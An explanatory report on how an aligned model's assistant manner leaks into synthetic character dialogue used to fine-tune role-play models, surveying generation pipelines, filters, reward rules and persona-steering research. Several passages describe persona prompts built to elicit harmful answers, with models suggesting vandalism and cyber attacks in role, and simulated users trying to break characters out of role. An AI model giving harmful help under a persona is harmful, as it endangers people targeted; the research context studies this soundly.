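# The assistant's voice in synthetic role-play training data

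## What does it mean for role-play training data to carry an assistant's voice?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, which produces a base model. A base model only continues text. Given the first page of a ghost story, it writes more of the story. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes this as generating a continuation that fits the distribution of the training data. So when a conversation turns into a love triangle, the model tends to play the rejected lover, a stock figure in human writing.

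Chat products run on aligned models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and to be helpful, honest and harmless. This training also gives the models a recognisable manner. They hedge and explain, stay courteous when insulted, reassure people who sound upset, and often give way when someone objects. The term "assistant voice" covers this wording, tone and conduct.

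Some uses need a model that talks like somebody else. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, list game characters, virtual presenters, tutoring and companionship. They cite a May 2025 industry report that Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented personalities, had over 25 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters. The easiest way to get a character is to prompt for one. An aligned model told that it is a British nobleman will answer elegantly. But the effect is shallow, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the character tends to break when the conversation runs long or the scene changes. Developers who want a steadier character take a model whose weights they can change and train it on dialogue to produce a character model.

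The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. In *BEYOND DIALOGUE* (2024), an example pairs a character profile, which serves as the prompt, with a piece of dialogue, which serves as the label. The profile describes who the character is: traits, history, manner of speech. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *CogDual*, write the training objective as

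$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the input (the profile, the scene, the other characters and the dialogue so far), $y$ is the example output of $N$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. Training lowers the loss by raising those probabilities. The formula has no term for whether a token suits the character. If a pirate's example reply opens with "I understand your concern", training raises the probability of that opening just as it raises the probability of the threat that follows.

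It therefore matters who wrote the replies, and strong aligned models wrote many of them. *Large Language Models are Superpositions of All Characters* (2024) mentions an earlier project that used GPT-4 to expand human-annotated material into 1,034 dialogues of 250 characters, and another that used GPT-3.5 to generate its data. *Role-playing Prompt Framework* (2024) had GPT-4o write question-and-answer dialogues and then fine-tuned several open models on them. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and the model that writes the dialogue is the generator. *Role-playing Prompt Framework* includes a character's catchphrases and behavioural traits in what fine-tuning should pass on. The worry is that fine-tuning may also pass on the generator's own catchphrases and traits.

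### Courtesy in a butler and in a torturer

Contamination is the assistant's voice appearing in a character's lines when the profile and the scene do not call for it. A butler who suggests that one might perhaps consider the grey waistcoat is polite, deferential and full of hedges, but he is in character. A torturer who tells his prisoner that he understands how stressful this must be is usually out of character, unless his profile makes exquisite manners part of his cruelty and the courtesy is frightening.

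A list of forbidden words can't determine whether a reply carries an assistant's voice, because the same comforting sentence can suit one role and be wrong for another. *Test-Time-Matching* (2025) prints a reply in which Albus Dumbledore tells an anxious visitor, "Fear not, my dear boy", and promises that all will become clear. Readers expect such reassurance from Dumbledore. In *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of whether models keep to a role specification, the antagonist has to be threatening, contemptuous or coldly amused, and genuine concern for the players' wellbeing counts as a breach.

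Sometimes the developer wants the model to keep the assistant's voice. *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs* (2024) trains a model to keep its neutral, concise tone when a user tells it that it is Bill Gates, and the scoring prompt gives zero to a reply that speaks as another character. That may be sensible for a general chatbot, but a reply in the assistant's tone would be a defect in a data set for character models.

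### Phrases, register, conduct

Assistant voice shows up in three layers, and the most visible is fixed phrases such as "As an AI" and "I'd be happy to help". *The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives examples from Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. When prompted to act as a judge, the model introduced itself as "Judge LawBot, an AI designed to emulate the role of a judge". When prompted to act as a group facilitator, it said that it had no physical origin story as humans do. Both examples are outputs from a model playing a role, not training data. They also came from questions about the speaker's own name and nature, and such answers are less likely in a scene like a tavern brawl.

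Register is harder to pin down. It includes hedges that qualify nothing, considerations laid out in a balanced list, and explanations that nobody in the scene asked for. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that simulates scenes from novels, gives its LLM judge (a language model that scores text) a list that includes overly diplomatic phrasing, formulaic emotion, unnaturally smooth turn-taking and the habit of restating what someone said before replying to it. Its example is a street-tough character who says "That's a really valid point, and I understand where you're coming from". The judge must also mark down helpful, verbose or moralising speech "unless that's their personality", so the judgement again depends on the character's profile.

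Conduct is what the character does through speech, such as agreeing, reassuring, conceding or offering help. A character can behave like an assistant without sounding like one, as when a spy speaks in perfect street slang but hands over the map just because somebody asked nicely. Zong and colleagues treat cooperation without a motive as generic AI behaviour and score it separately from style.

There is some evidence that the internal features behind this kind of conduct stay active during role-play. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the small model Gemma-3-4B-IT with a tool that splits a model's internal state into separate features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for each of the four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog). This family of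 features was nearly inactive when the model wrote characters in a story instead. However, the study measured internal activity, not finished dialogue, and its prompts were messages from emotional users, which invite validation. The study also complicates the division of the assistant's voice into layers, because it found no feature that imposed only the assistant's style and left everything else intact. Phrases, register and conduct are best treated as categories for sorting lines of text, and a model may not store them separately.

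### A scene at Emond's Field

Liu and colleagues print a scene that shows the assistant's register and conduct without any stock phrases. They attribute it to *The Dragon Reborn*, the third novel of Robert Jordan's fantasy series *The Wheel of Time*, though the events are from the fourth, *The Shadow Rising*. Villagers have just beaten off an attack by monsters called Trollocs. Their leader, Perrin, is still weak after a healing. Faile, according to her profile, supports him but tries to keep him from overexerting himself. Verin knows about the Ways, the paths by which the enemy travels, and Tomas is with her. In the test, a model plays each of the four in turn, using the plot and the character descriptions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played them without special training.

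| Speaker | Exchange extracted from the novel | GPT-4o in the same part | Where the assistant shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrin | "Twice that, and they might have broken through to the village." | "What do you think our next move should be?" | Conduct: an estimate of the danger becomes a request for input |
| Tomas | "You've a good natural eye." | "Let's rally the community, reminding them of our shared history and resilience." | Register and conduct: a fighter's judgement becomes encouragement |
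| Verin | "Not likely. At least, not yet." | "Your insights on the villagers' morale and readiness would be invaluable." | Register: the compliment of a colleague in a meeting |
| Faile | "I will haul you back to the inn by your ear" | "I'll help organize the villagers and ensure supplies are distributed." | Conduct: a threat becomes an offer of help |

All four characters use the word "ensure" within six turns of GPT-4o's version, though it never appears in the extracted exchange. Perrin and Faile have an identical private thought: "I'm terrified, but I must appear strong." No character contradicts another, and Perrin closes by thanking Faile, telling Verin that her insights will be crucial and asking everyone to get organised.

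The word "insights" probably came from the prompt, since the scene description already had Verin and Tomas "offering their insights". Planning is also in character for people who expect a second attack. It is much harder to defend four characters planning in the same voice, or Faile saying "We must act quickly" when her profile has her holding Perrin back.

The extracted exchange is not free of assistant-like moves either, and this is what makes it such a good comparison. Verin hedges: not even one of the enemy's most powerful servants could bring a large party through the Ways safely, she thinks. Tomas pays a compliment. Perrin gives way to Faile and reminds her that she has already talked him out of riding off. But Verin's hedge limits a particular claim about a particular road, Tomas praises Perrin for reading the attack correctly, and Perrin concedes to a woman who has just threatened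 his ear. Take the names off GPT-4o's lines and most of them could move to another speaker without anyone noticing. (The bracketed thought before Faile's threat, that she must keep him from doing anything rash, is a good deal flatter than the threat. Dialogue extracted from novels needs checking too.)

OpenAI's o1-preview produced much the same meeting in the same scene. Its Verin gives a gentle smile and asks, "Shall we discuss how best to prepare?" But this is only one scene, and Liu and colleagues printed it to contrast with their own system, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. Shared wording is also not always a sign of an assistant's voice. In the version by one of their own fine-tuned models, Faile and Verin speak an identical sentence of agreement, which may come as much from the model repeating itself as from an assistant's politeness. GPT-4o's lines are also test output,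 and would become contaminated training data only if somebody saved them as example replies.

In an invented example of the contrast, a moneylender whose profile calls him curt and merciless answers a fisherman who has begged for another month.

> Clean: "Thursday. Or I take the boat, and you can explain it to your brother."

> Contaminated: "I understand this is a difficult time, and a month isn't unreasonable. Perhaps we could find an arrangement that works for both of us?"

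The sympathy and the "perhaps" are part of the moneylender's register, while granting the month is part of his conduct. An editor who fixed only the register might write "Fine. A month," which sounds like a moneylender but still has him give in for no reason.

### Other ways to be out of character

"Out of character" is the wider term, for any line that conflicts with the profile or the scene, whatever the cause. If the moneylender threatens to seize a horse that the fisherman has never owned, the line contains a factual error, even if the voice is suitably menacing. *Test-Time-Matching* handles memory, personality and linguistic style as separate components, and the Emond's Field scene shows why that helps. A model fine-tuned on CoSER, a data set of dialogue from novels, gives the scene a livelier temper than GPT-4o does but is less accurate. Its Tomas snaps "You listen to these old fools?",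 which no assistant would say. But it also puts a legendary horn in Perrin's belt and has Verin claim that a group of human soldiers, the Whitecloaks, advised the Trollocs to attack.

Published scores often combine these faults. On the CoSER benchmark, with GPT-4o as judge, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 75.36 for storyline quality and 41.62 for character fidelity. The gap is consistent with a fluent story whose characters are indistinct. But character fidelity covers knowledge and relationships as well as style and behaviour, so the score does not measure how much of the shortfall comes from the assistant's voice.

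Forgetting the profile is a fault that develops over a long chat. The moneylender is merciless for forty turns and then starts to ask how the fisherman is sleeping. Zong and colleagues have their judge penalise characters who begin well and slowly become more generic, more "helpful" or more emotionally balanced than the story warrants. Forgetting and contamination can occur together, since a character who loses his profile may slip into the assistant's manner. But contamination can also appear at the start of a chat, as when GPT-4o's Perrin asks for input in his first speech.

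Outright refusal is the easiest to separate. The model drops the role of the moneylender and says that it cannot take part in threats. *RoleFUZZER* has a separate rule for this, which forbids talk of prompts, scoring or "my safety rules". A simple search will find most refusals. The moneylender who agrees to a payment plan is harder to catch because he stays in the fiction. His line has the right format, answers what the fisherman said and moves the scene along, so a filter built to catch refusals would miss it.

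## How is synthetic character dialogue made, and where does the assistant's voice enter?

A developer who needs thousands of dialogues for a character model usually collects or writes character profiles, invents scenes or questions, has a generator answer in character, simulates the person the character is talking to, filters the results and trains on what remains. The assistant's voice enters most obviously through the generator's answers, but the profile may soften the character before the generator writes any dialogue, and a filter can remove the replies that sound least like an assistant.

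Three published pipelines show how developers have handled these steps. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) had GPT models imitate characters from film and television. *OpenCharacter* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of invented characters instead. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Gan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built characters for games at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and had two models hold whole conversations.

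| Step | *RoleLLM* | *OpenCharacter* | KuaiRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 100 screen characters, most of them described by GPT-4 | About 20,000 invented people, written by GPT-4o | 25 characters from a novel and its setting, in 50 prompts |
| What the character answers | 2,979 general instructions and 20,484 questions about the roles | 102,084 general instructions | Messages from a simulated player |
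| Generator | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-3 70B Instruct in the final version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Other speaker | None | None: the user's lines come from existing data | Qwen2.5-14B in ten user styles |
| Model trained | LLaMA-7B and ChatGLM2-6B | LLaMA-3 8B | Qwen3, in 8B and 4B sizes |

### Profiles and scenes

*RoleLLM* used GPT-4 to describe each English-speaking character's personality, life experience, main storyline and "personality changes", and the developers checked the descriptions. The profile of Sherlock Holmes mentions his sharp wit and his trouble with people, then has him "developing deeper empathy and forming meaningful relationships". That may be a fair summary of where some version of Holmes ends up, but the description goes into the prompt for every answer, so the generator can write the kinder Holmes from his first line. A judge who compares that line with the profile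 will find nothing wrong, because the profile includes the same softening.

The profiles in *OpenCharacter* start from Persona Hub, a public collection of one-sentence descriptions that mostly give a person's profession and interests. GPT-4o expands each description into a profile with a name, age, gender, race, birthplace, appearance, general experience and personality. It isn't asked to describe how the person talks or what they want from anyone. The example printed in the paper is Eleanor Whitfield, a 42-year-old writer with rectangular glasses who is "deeply inquisitive" and respects history. One example can't represent all 20,000 characters, but a collection built on professional expertise will contain many whom a stranger might consult, much as users consult an assistant.

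Gan and colleagues use a fuller template, with sections for speaking style, behaviour in particular situations, the limits of the character's knowledge, sample lines, and the player's relationship with the character. The character uses a nickname and a casual tone with a close friend but is more formal and polite with a stranger, so some of the courtesy in this data is deliberate.

The choice of scene also affects what a model learns. *VITA-QinYu* (2026), which presents a speech model that can act and sing, takes character profiles from audiobooks and builds 80,000 scripts of 8 to 15 turns around them. Its example puts a "gentle snack shop owner" into a casual purchase conversation, where every polite line is in character. But a data set made mostly of such scenes would give a model little practice at refusing anyone, even if the assistant's voice had contaminated none of the lines.

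### The character in the assistant's seat

Much early training data for characters consists of questions and answers, partly because developers already had large sets of questions. Wang, Peng and colleagues sampled 1,500 English instructions from data sets for training general assistants, and another 1,479 in Chinese. They gave GPT-4 a character's description, some catchphrases, five exchanges retrieved from the script and formatted as earlier chat turns, and then the instruction. GPT-4's answers to these instructions make up 147,609 of the 168,093 samples, or about 88 per cent.

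In one example, someone asks Hannibal Lecter, the cannibal psychiatrist, how many items are in a list containing an apple, a banana and a cherry. "Three, my dear," he answers, and calls it a charming little selection of fruits. The wording is a decent imitation of Lecter, but he behaves like an assistant, doing a stranger's chore correctly and at once. The person asking wants only the answer, and Lecter has no history with them and nothing to gain by lying. He also has only one turn, and a good answer uses it to give information.

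Hans Landa, the SS colonel from *Inglourious Basterds*, is asked to name five famous French writers. He says French literature doesn't much interest him, then names five anyway. In an actual scene, Landa would have a reason to withhold the names or to ask why the other person wants them. The instruction gives him no such reason, and a reply that didn't answer would look like a bad sample.

Wang, Peng and colleagues included the sentence "Don't be verbose or too formal or polite when speaking" in their prompt for GPT-4. So developers knew about the assistant's register in 2023 and tried to keep it out of the dialogue. But the instruction covers only register, so the character remains just as willing to answer.

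The pipeline used GPT-3.5 for questions about the characters' own lives, and the prompt itself contained the assistant's voice. Its worked examples feature Tony Stark, the brash inventor who becomes Iron Man. In one, Stark is asked what Captain America's weakness would be if the two were enemies, and he replies that "it's important to remember" that the captain is "a complex character with both strengths and weaknesses". The example is meant to show what makes a question complete, but it also gave GPT-3.5 a sample of how a character answers. Wang, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that these role-specific samples have a less distinct speaking style than the GPT-4 ones, and attribute this to fewer demonstrations of the character's real dialogue.

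In one sample from the finished data, Sheldon Cooper, the inflexible physicist of *The Big Bang Theory*, is asked how he balances academic ambition with his struggle to adapt to change. He credits "cultivating an openness to new experiences and perspectives" and calls failure a natural part of learning. Unlike the Emond's Field dialogue, this answer is training data, and by any reasonable reading of the character, it is contaminated by the assistant's voice. The wording of the question contributed, since it resembles a job interview question and invites the kind of answer a candidate would give.

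Liu, Kumdam and colleagues (2026) object to interview questions for another reason in *Operation Veja*. They argue that asking a character about its values one at a time teaches a model to treat each value as an isolated formula. A character whose profile says "open with strangers" then blurts out whatever it thinks, even when the situation calls for tact. They expect generator-written dialogue to fail in the same way, with characters who are "overly mean" or share too much. This is nearly the opposite of an assistant's manner, so a bad interview answer need not be polite.

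In a small test by Liu, Kumdam and colleagues, fifteen people used a detailed profile to write conversations with one character, the guarded scientist Makise Kurisu from the game *Steins;Gate*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro generated others. An LLM judge preferred the human-written dialogue 43 times and the generated dialogue 28 times, with 29 ties. Liu, Kumdam and colleagues call the difference significant, but a two-sided sign test on the 71 comparisons that weren't ties gives a p-value of about 0.10. They also acknowledge that the test can't separate the effect of the profile from the effect of human writing. The judge's published criticisms of the generated conversations are about Kurisu speaking Chinese and an out-of-place sexual scene, not the assistant's voice.

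### Rewriting an assistant's answer

*OpenCharacter* takes the question-and-answer format much further. It draws on LIMA and Alpaca, two sets of instructions with answers for training assistants, and on 50,000 instructions from Persona Hub. Each instruction goes to three randomly chosen characters, which yields about 306,000 pairs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues try two ways of getting the character's reply. If $x$ is the instruction, $y$ the existing answer and $y_C$ the answer of character $C$, then rewriting and generation are

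$$(x, y) \xrightarrow{\;C\;} (x, y_C) \qquad\text{and}\qquad x \xrightarrow{\;C\;} y_C$$

In rewriting, the generator changes the style of an assistant's finished answer, while in generation it works from the question alone. The prompts for both methods begin with "You are a helpful assistant" and then ask the generator to imagine the character.

The paper prints a rewritten reply and a generated reply to a question from LIMA about whether brain cells can move. The rewritten reply begins "Ah, what a fascinating inquiry!" and keeps the references of the original answer. The generated reply begins "What a fascinating question!", puts the speaker among dusty tomes and scribbled notes, and then explains axons for two paragraphs, including the phrase "it's essential to note". An inquisitive scholar might well enjoy the question, so neither reply is plainly out of character. It is hard to see how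 a character could stay bored or hostile in the same format.

The training prompt is another source of the assistant's voice. It contains a character profile, an instruction to stay in character and a final sentence, "Be helpful and harmless to the user's requests." The training loss counts only the reply, so the model doesn't learn to write that sentence. But every character in training comes with the instruction to help, so the model has no examples of a character who is free to be unhelpful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison with a model trained without the sentence.

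Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared generated and rewritten replies by fine-tuning LLaMA-3 8B on each. They tested the resulting models on a shortened version of PersonaGym, in which GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria. With the same instructions, the same generator and a base model as the starting point, the model trained on generated replies averaged 4.64 and the one trained on rewritten replies averaged 4.21. On linguistic habits, the criterion closest to voice, they scored 4.17 and 3.81. The researchers suspect that the older answers were poor and that rewriting made them worse. A rewritten reply may also keep the structure of the assistant's answer while adopting the character's vocabulary, but the experiment doesn't test that.

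The choice of generator also made a difference. GPT-4o scored 3.69 on linguistic habits, and LLaMA-3 70B Instruct scored 4.38. In all four matched comparisons, models trained on GPT-4o's replies scored lower than models trained on LLaMA's, for example 3.89 against 4.31. A low score means the speech suits the persona badly. The speech may sound like an assistant or just be bland, so these figures don't measure contamination directly.

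*The Oscars of AI Theater* (2024), a survey, claims that more helpful models are less effective at role-playing. The PersonaGym scores in *OpenCharacter* don't fit this claim neatly. For every mix of training data, the model that started from the aligned version of LLaMA-3 8B scored 0.02 to 0.16 points higher on average than the one that started from the base version. But PersonaGym consists of questions put to a persona, and one of its criteria is avoiding toxic replies, so it favors a willing, inoffensive character.

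### Simulating the other speaker

In longer dialogues, a second model usually plays the other speaker. *SPASM* (2026), which proposes a more stable way to generate such dialogue, describes speakers who drift from their personas and start to echo each other. It offers three hypotheses about the cause: confusion over role labels, habits from alignment training, and a feedback loop between the models. Confusion over labels is plausible because chat models normally write the turns marked "assistant", so a model playing an angry customer may also be writing in the assistant's slot. If the feedback hypothesis is right, two courteous models would make each other more courteous.

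Gan and colleagues put most of their effort into the simulated user. They took 12 characters from a novel, invented 13 more in the same setting, and wrote two versions of each, one for male players and one for female players, for a total of 50 character prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, played the characters. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model from Alibaba, played the users, writing in ten styles with the emojis, fragments, slang and missing punctuation of real chats.

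Even with these styles, the simulated users could be too well behaved, so the pipeline inserts a temporary instruction from a library of behaviours before a user's turn. These behaviours include being uncooperative, changing the subject, making typing errors, asking about something said earlier, and trying to trick the character out of its role. Gan and colleagues found that this works better than changing the user's opening prompt, because the instruction is closer to the text the model is about to write.

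This removes one source of easy agreement. A fisherman who insults the moneylender gives him a reason to be merciless. But the instruction goes only to the user. Claude still decides how the character reacts, and an aligned model may respond to an insult with patience. Gan and colleagues don't describe any instruction telling characters not to give in, or report how often Claude's characters placated a difficult user.

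Gan and colleagues first generated twenty 15-turn dialogues for each pairing of character and user, but the model trained on them became noticeably worse after about ten turns. They replaced these with four dialogues at each of five lengths (5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 turns), which used roughly the same amount of text and eased the problem.

### Filters that miss it

Wang, Peng and colleagues cleaned the data for *RoleLLM* with four rules that drop answers if they stop mid-sentence, reveal that an AI wrote them (such as by beginning "As a language model"), start with the character's name, or refuse. The second rule removes some fixed phrases, but no rule covers unwanted courtesy or explanation.

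The rule against refusals can even do harm, because its wording does not distinguish between a model declining to answer and a character declining to answer. The filter did let some rude replies through. Asked for the boiling point of water, Stifler, the foul-mouthed teenager from *American Pie*, swears at the person asking and says he is no scientist. But the paper's list of invalid samples includes one in which Colonel Jessep, the Marine officer from *A Few Good Men*, answers a request to search the web with "I don't do internet searches, I lead Marines." The reviewers accepted his style but rejected the sample at the last, strictest question, for reasons the paper does not give.

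That human review covered 100 samples from each of the two parts of the data. All of them addressed the instruction. Reviewers found that 84 per cent reflected the character's style and personality, and 77 per cent also did so correctly and elegantly. Such figures for a data set itself are rare, but these don't show how many of the failures sounded like an assistant. The examples suggest that reviewers caught some assistant-sounding answers and missed others. They failed an answer in which Thor calmly weighs his brother's motives and inner struggles, but passed Sheldon's speech about openness on all three questions.

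An automatic filter for the role-specific questions removed another 30 per cent of candidates, using a confidence score that GPT-3.5 gave its own work. The score measures whether a question is complete or factual, so an answer written entirely in an assistant's voice could still get the top score. KuaiRP's filter deletes profile entries that no reply in a dialogue reflects, but leaves Claude's lines unchanged.

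### Repairs after fine-tuning

Even the test of a character model can favour the generator's style. Wang, Peng and colleagues scored their models by word overlap with reference answers, one set of which GPT-4 wrote while playing the characters. LLaMA-7B averaged 36.2 after training on the synthetic data and 8.1 after training on the original script dialogue. The researchers attribute the gap to noise in the scripts, but the scripts also contain no answers to general instructions, and a model that picked up GPT-4's way of answering would score higher for that alone. Human raters and GPT-4 also judged the synthetic-data model favourably against several other systems, though the published comparison by human raters leaves out the script-trained model.

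Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3 on Claude's dialogue with supervised fine-tuning and examined its output. They call Qwen3 a base model, but it already follows instructions and calls software tools, so it counts as an aligned model in this report. After fine-tuning, its replies tended to become too long as a conversation went on. It also sometimes broke the markup that separates actions from speech, and sometimes copied lines word for word from earlier turns.

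They corrected these with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The score is

$$r = \min(r_{\text{format}},\, r_{\text{length}},\, r_{\text{diversity}})$$

Each part is either 0 or 1, so a reply has to pass all three checks to earn anything. The format check looks at the markup. The length check requires between 1 and 100 characters of text outside the marked actions. The diversity check compares each sentence $a$ of the reply with each earlier sentence $b$ by the same character, leaving out very short ones, and calculates

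$$J(a,b) = \frac{|G_2(a) \cap G_2(b)|}{|G_2(a) \cup G_2(b)|}$$

where $G_2$ is the set of two-character sequences in a sentence. If any pair scores above 0.4, the reply fails.

The rules reduced the faults they target. On the lab's own benchmark, the 8B model's length score rose from 81.76 after fine-tuning to 98.50 after reinforcement learning, and its diversity score rose from 85.23 to 94.92. Some of the diversity gain is to be expected, since the benchmark measures diversity in much the same way as the reward does. Character consistency, the share of a checklist of profile traits that the character displays, barely changed, from 86.21 to 86.02.

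None of the three rewards targets assistant tone. Suppose the moneylender says, "I understand this is a difficult time. Take another month." He earns the full reward because the markup is correct, the reply's 58 characters are within the 100-character limit, and he has said nothing like it before. If he repeats the first sentence word for word two turns later, he fails. But he passes if he instead says "I know how hard this must be for you", which has a similarity score of about 0.10 with the earlier sentence. The rules may still remove some assistant voice by accident, since the length limit leaves little room for a lecture and the ban on repetition stops a character from reusing one stock phrase of comfort.

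Supervised fine-tuning made the model more guarded. On the lab's single-turn safety tests, the 8B model's score for avoiding political topics rose from 81.95 to 97.74, and its score for resisting attempts to break the role rose from 42.49 to 73.51. The simulated users had deliberately tried to break the role, so the training data included Claude's responses to such attempts. Gan and colleagues count the higher scores as a success, and a game company has good reason to. The scores measure whether a character avoids a topic or keeps its role, but not whether a moneylender, for example, sounds like a customer service desk while doing so.

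Fine-tuning had damaged the model's ability to call tools, so in the last stage Gan and colleagues distilled the role-playing model back into the original Qwen3, first on formats and dialogue style and then on knowledge of the fictional world. This restored the tool-calling scores. Any assistant-like manner in Claude's dialogue could therefore reach the final model through two rounds of imitation. The published scores do not measure tone in either round.

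## Why does an aligned model keep its own manner when it plays someone else?

The usual explanation is that post-training, which turns a base model into an aligned one, mainly teaches it to play a helpful assistant, and this character becomes its default. A role prompt then moves the model only part of the way from that default. For example, a model told to play a merciless moneylender speaks curtly but still gives the borrower an extra month to repay.

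Most of the evidence comes from open models, because researchers can read their internal state while they play a part. At each layer, this state is a long list of numbers for every token. A trait or role can correspond to a direction in those numbers. Researchers can strengthen a trait by adding its direction while the model writes, which is called steering. These experiments measured models playing a part, not data sets of character dialogue or character models trained on them.

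### From consultant to ghost

*The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, looked for such a direction in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers drew up 275 roles, among them a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each role had five system prompts (standing instructions that come before a chat), and the models answered the same 240 questions in every role. One question asks how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. An LLM judge threw out answers in which the model had not taken on the role. The researchers then averaged the internal state over the remaining answers for each role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. At a given layer, the axis is

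$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar{h}_r$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{default}}$ is the average state when the model answers as itself, $\bar{h}_r$ is the average state in role $r$, and $R$ is the set of roles the model fully played.

A subtraction like this always yields a direction, even if it means nothing. So the researchers also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the roles differ most. The first component ran from fantastical figures such as the bard and the ghost to office roles such as the reviewer and the consultant, and any two of the three models ordered the roles along it in nearly the same way (correlations above 0.92). The default assistant sat near the office end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale from 0 to 1, but was somewhere in the middle on the other leading components. In a second analysis, which used 240 traits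 instead of roles, calm and methodical fell at one end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. Many of the traits a good antagonist needs are therefore far from the default.

To see what the axis does, the researchers steered models away from the assistant while the models played 50 roles close to it, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, models usually accept these roles but still describe themselves as an AI. When Qwen, playing an economist, was asked where it came from, it named the Alibaba laboratory that built it. With some steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. With more steering, the answers became mystical, and Qwen playing a debugger said, "I pray to the god of the code". Steering made the models more willing to take on another identity but gave little control over which one.

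Steering towards the assistant is more informative about contamination. The researchers tested it with existing prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving a model a bad character to play. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of the time. Steering towards the assistant cut that rate significantly, mostly without producing refusals. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, had suggested vandalism and cyber attacks. After steering, it recommended boycotts and reporting violations to the regulator. That answer is better for safety but would be unconvincing in a novel, because the character keeps his name and his cause but behaves like an assistant.

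Something similar happened when the researchers kept Qwen's state within a set distance of the assistant. The model still agreed to play an information broker who deals in insider tips, but it steered customers to ethical alternatives or turned them down.

We can learn more from these results about identity and harmlessness than about tone. The judge counted a role as fully played if the model gave itself another name or did not mention being an AI, so a model that played a moneylender graciously would pass. The role averages also include any courtesy that remained in the role-play answers, so the axis shows what changes when a model takes on a role, but not how much of the assistant remains.

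### A loose tether

The default is not very firm either. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. In simulated chats with no role prompt, the models stayed near the default when they helped with code but moved away from it when the user was in distress or wanted to talk about the model's own awareness. The user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but poorly predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10).

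In one long chat, Qwen again played the information broker. It moved away from the assistant persona when the user asked about the broker's background, because it had to invent a life for him. Practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back. After enough of them, the model was in its normal range and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

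This is a problem for pipelines that build character data from general instructions. Requests to count fruit or explain a procedure are the kind that draw a model back to its default, and *RoleLLM* and *OpenCharacter* sent their characters hundreds of thousands of them. No one has measured the axis on those data sets, so the link is an inference. But it suggests that the generator would be more likely to stay in character if the prompts asked about the character's past or set up scenes in which somebody wants something from him.

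### What base models already contain

The researchers also asked whether post-training creates the axis. They extracted it from the aligned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the matching base models. Base models don't answer questions, so they gave these models openings to continue, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When they steered towards the assistant, the speakers in the continuations were more often therapists and consultants, and more often friendly and kind. Fewer of them described a religious purpose.

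So the assistant seems to draw on helpful people who were already in the training text. In another test, the base version of Gemma read role-play answers that the aligned version had written. The first component of the base model's states had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the aligned model's, where 1 means the same direction. This shows that a base model can represent the difference between a consultant and a ghost. The test doesn't measure which of them the base model would write more naturally, because the aligned version wrote the text.

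### Playing a character and writing one

Danilov and colleagues provide more direct support for the "part of the way" claim. They compared Gemma-3-4B-IT answering as the assistant, answering as a persona, and writing a story with characters. In the middle layer they examined, role-play shared 44 of the selected features with the assistant and 14 with stories, while the assistant and stories shared only seven. Features behind the assistant's typical behaviour, such as offering help and inviting questions, were active on average in about 82 per cent of assistant samples and 57 per cent of role-play samples, but were nearly inactive in stories. The researchers report that a check on Llama-3.1-8B supports these findings.

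They also found two features that distinguish speaking as a character from describing one as an assistant. Suppressing these features made the model simplify the character, return to its usual speech and often open with an assistant's preamble. One of the two was active in nearly every sample for the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45 per cent for the English teacher, whose style was closest to the assistant's. Roles that resemble the assistant may therefore need the least immersion, and they are also the roles where an assistant's manner is easiest to excuse.

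A simpler reading of the story result is that the model had less reason to offer help because nobody in the story setting was waiting for an answer. Still, the finding suggests an easy experiment. A developer could ask the generator for a scene in prose and extract the dialogue, instead of having it reply in character to a chat message. Danilov and colleagues did not compare the quality of dialogue from the two methods.

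### The user's side of the chat

The assistant's manner also gets in the way when a model has to play the person asking for help. Developers use such simulated users to test their products, and the simulated users are too cooperative. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for a direction that separates the two sides of a chat. They took 720 real dialogues, spread evenly over 24 topics. The model, mainly Qwen 3.5 9B, wrote a reflection on each dialogue from the user's point of view and another from the assistant's. The user role vector at layer $\ell$ is the average difference between the two:

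$$\mathbf{v}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \mathbf{u}_{\ell,i} - \mathbf{a}_{\ell,i} \right)$$

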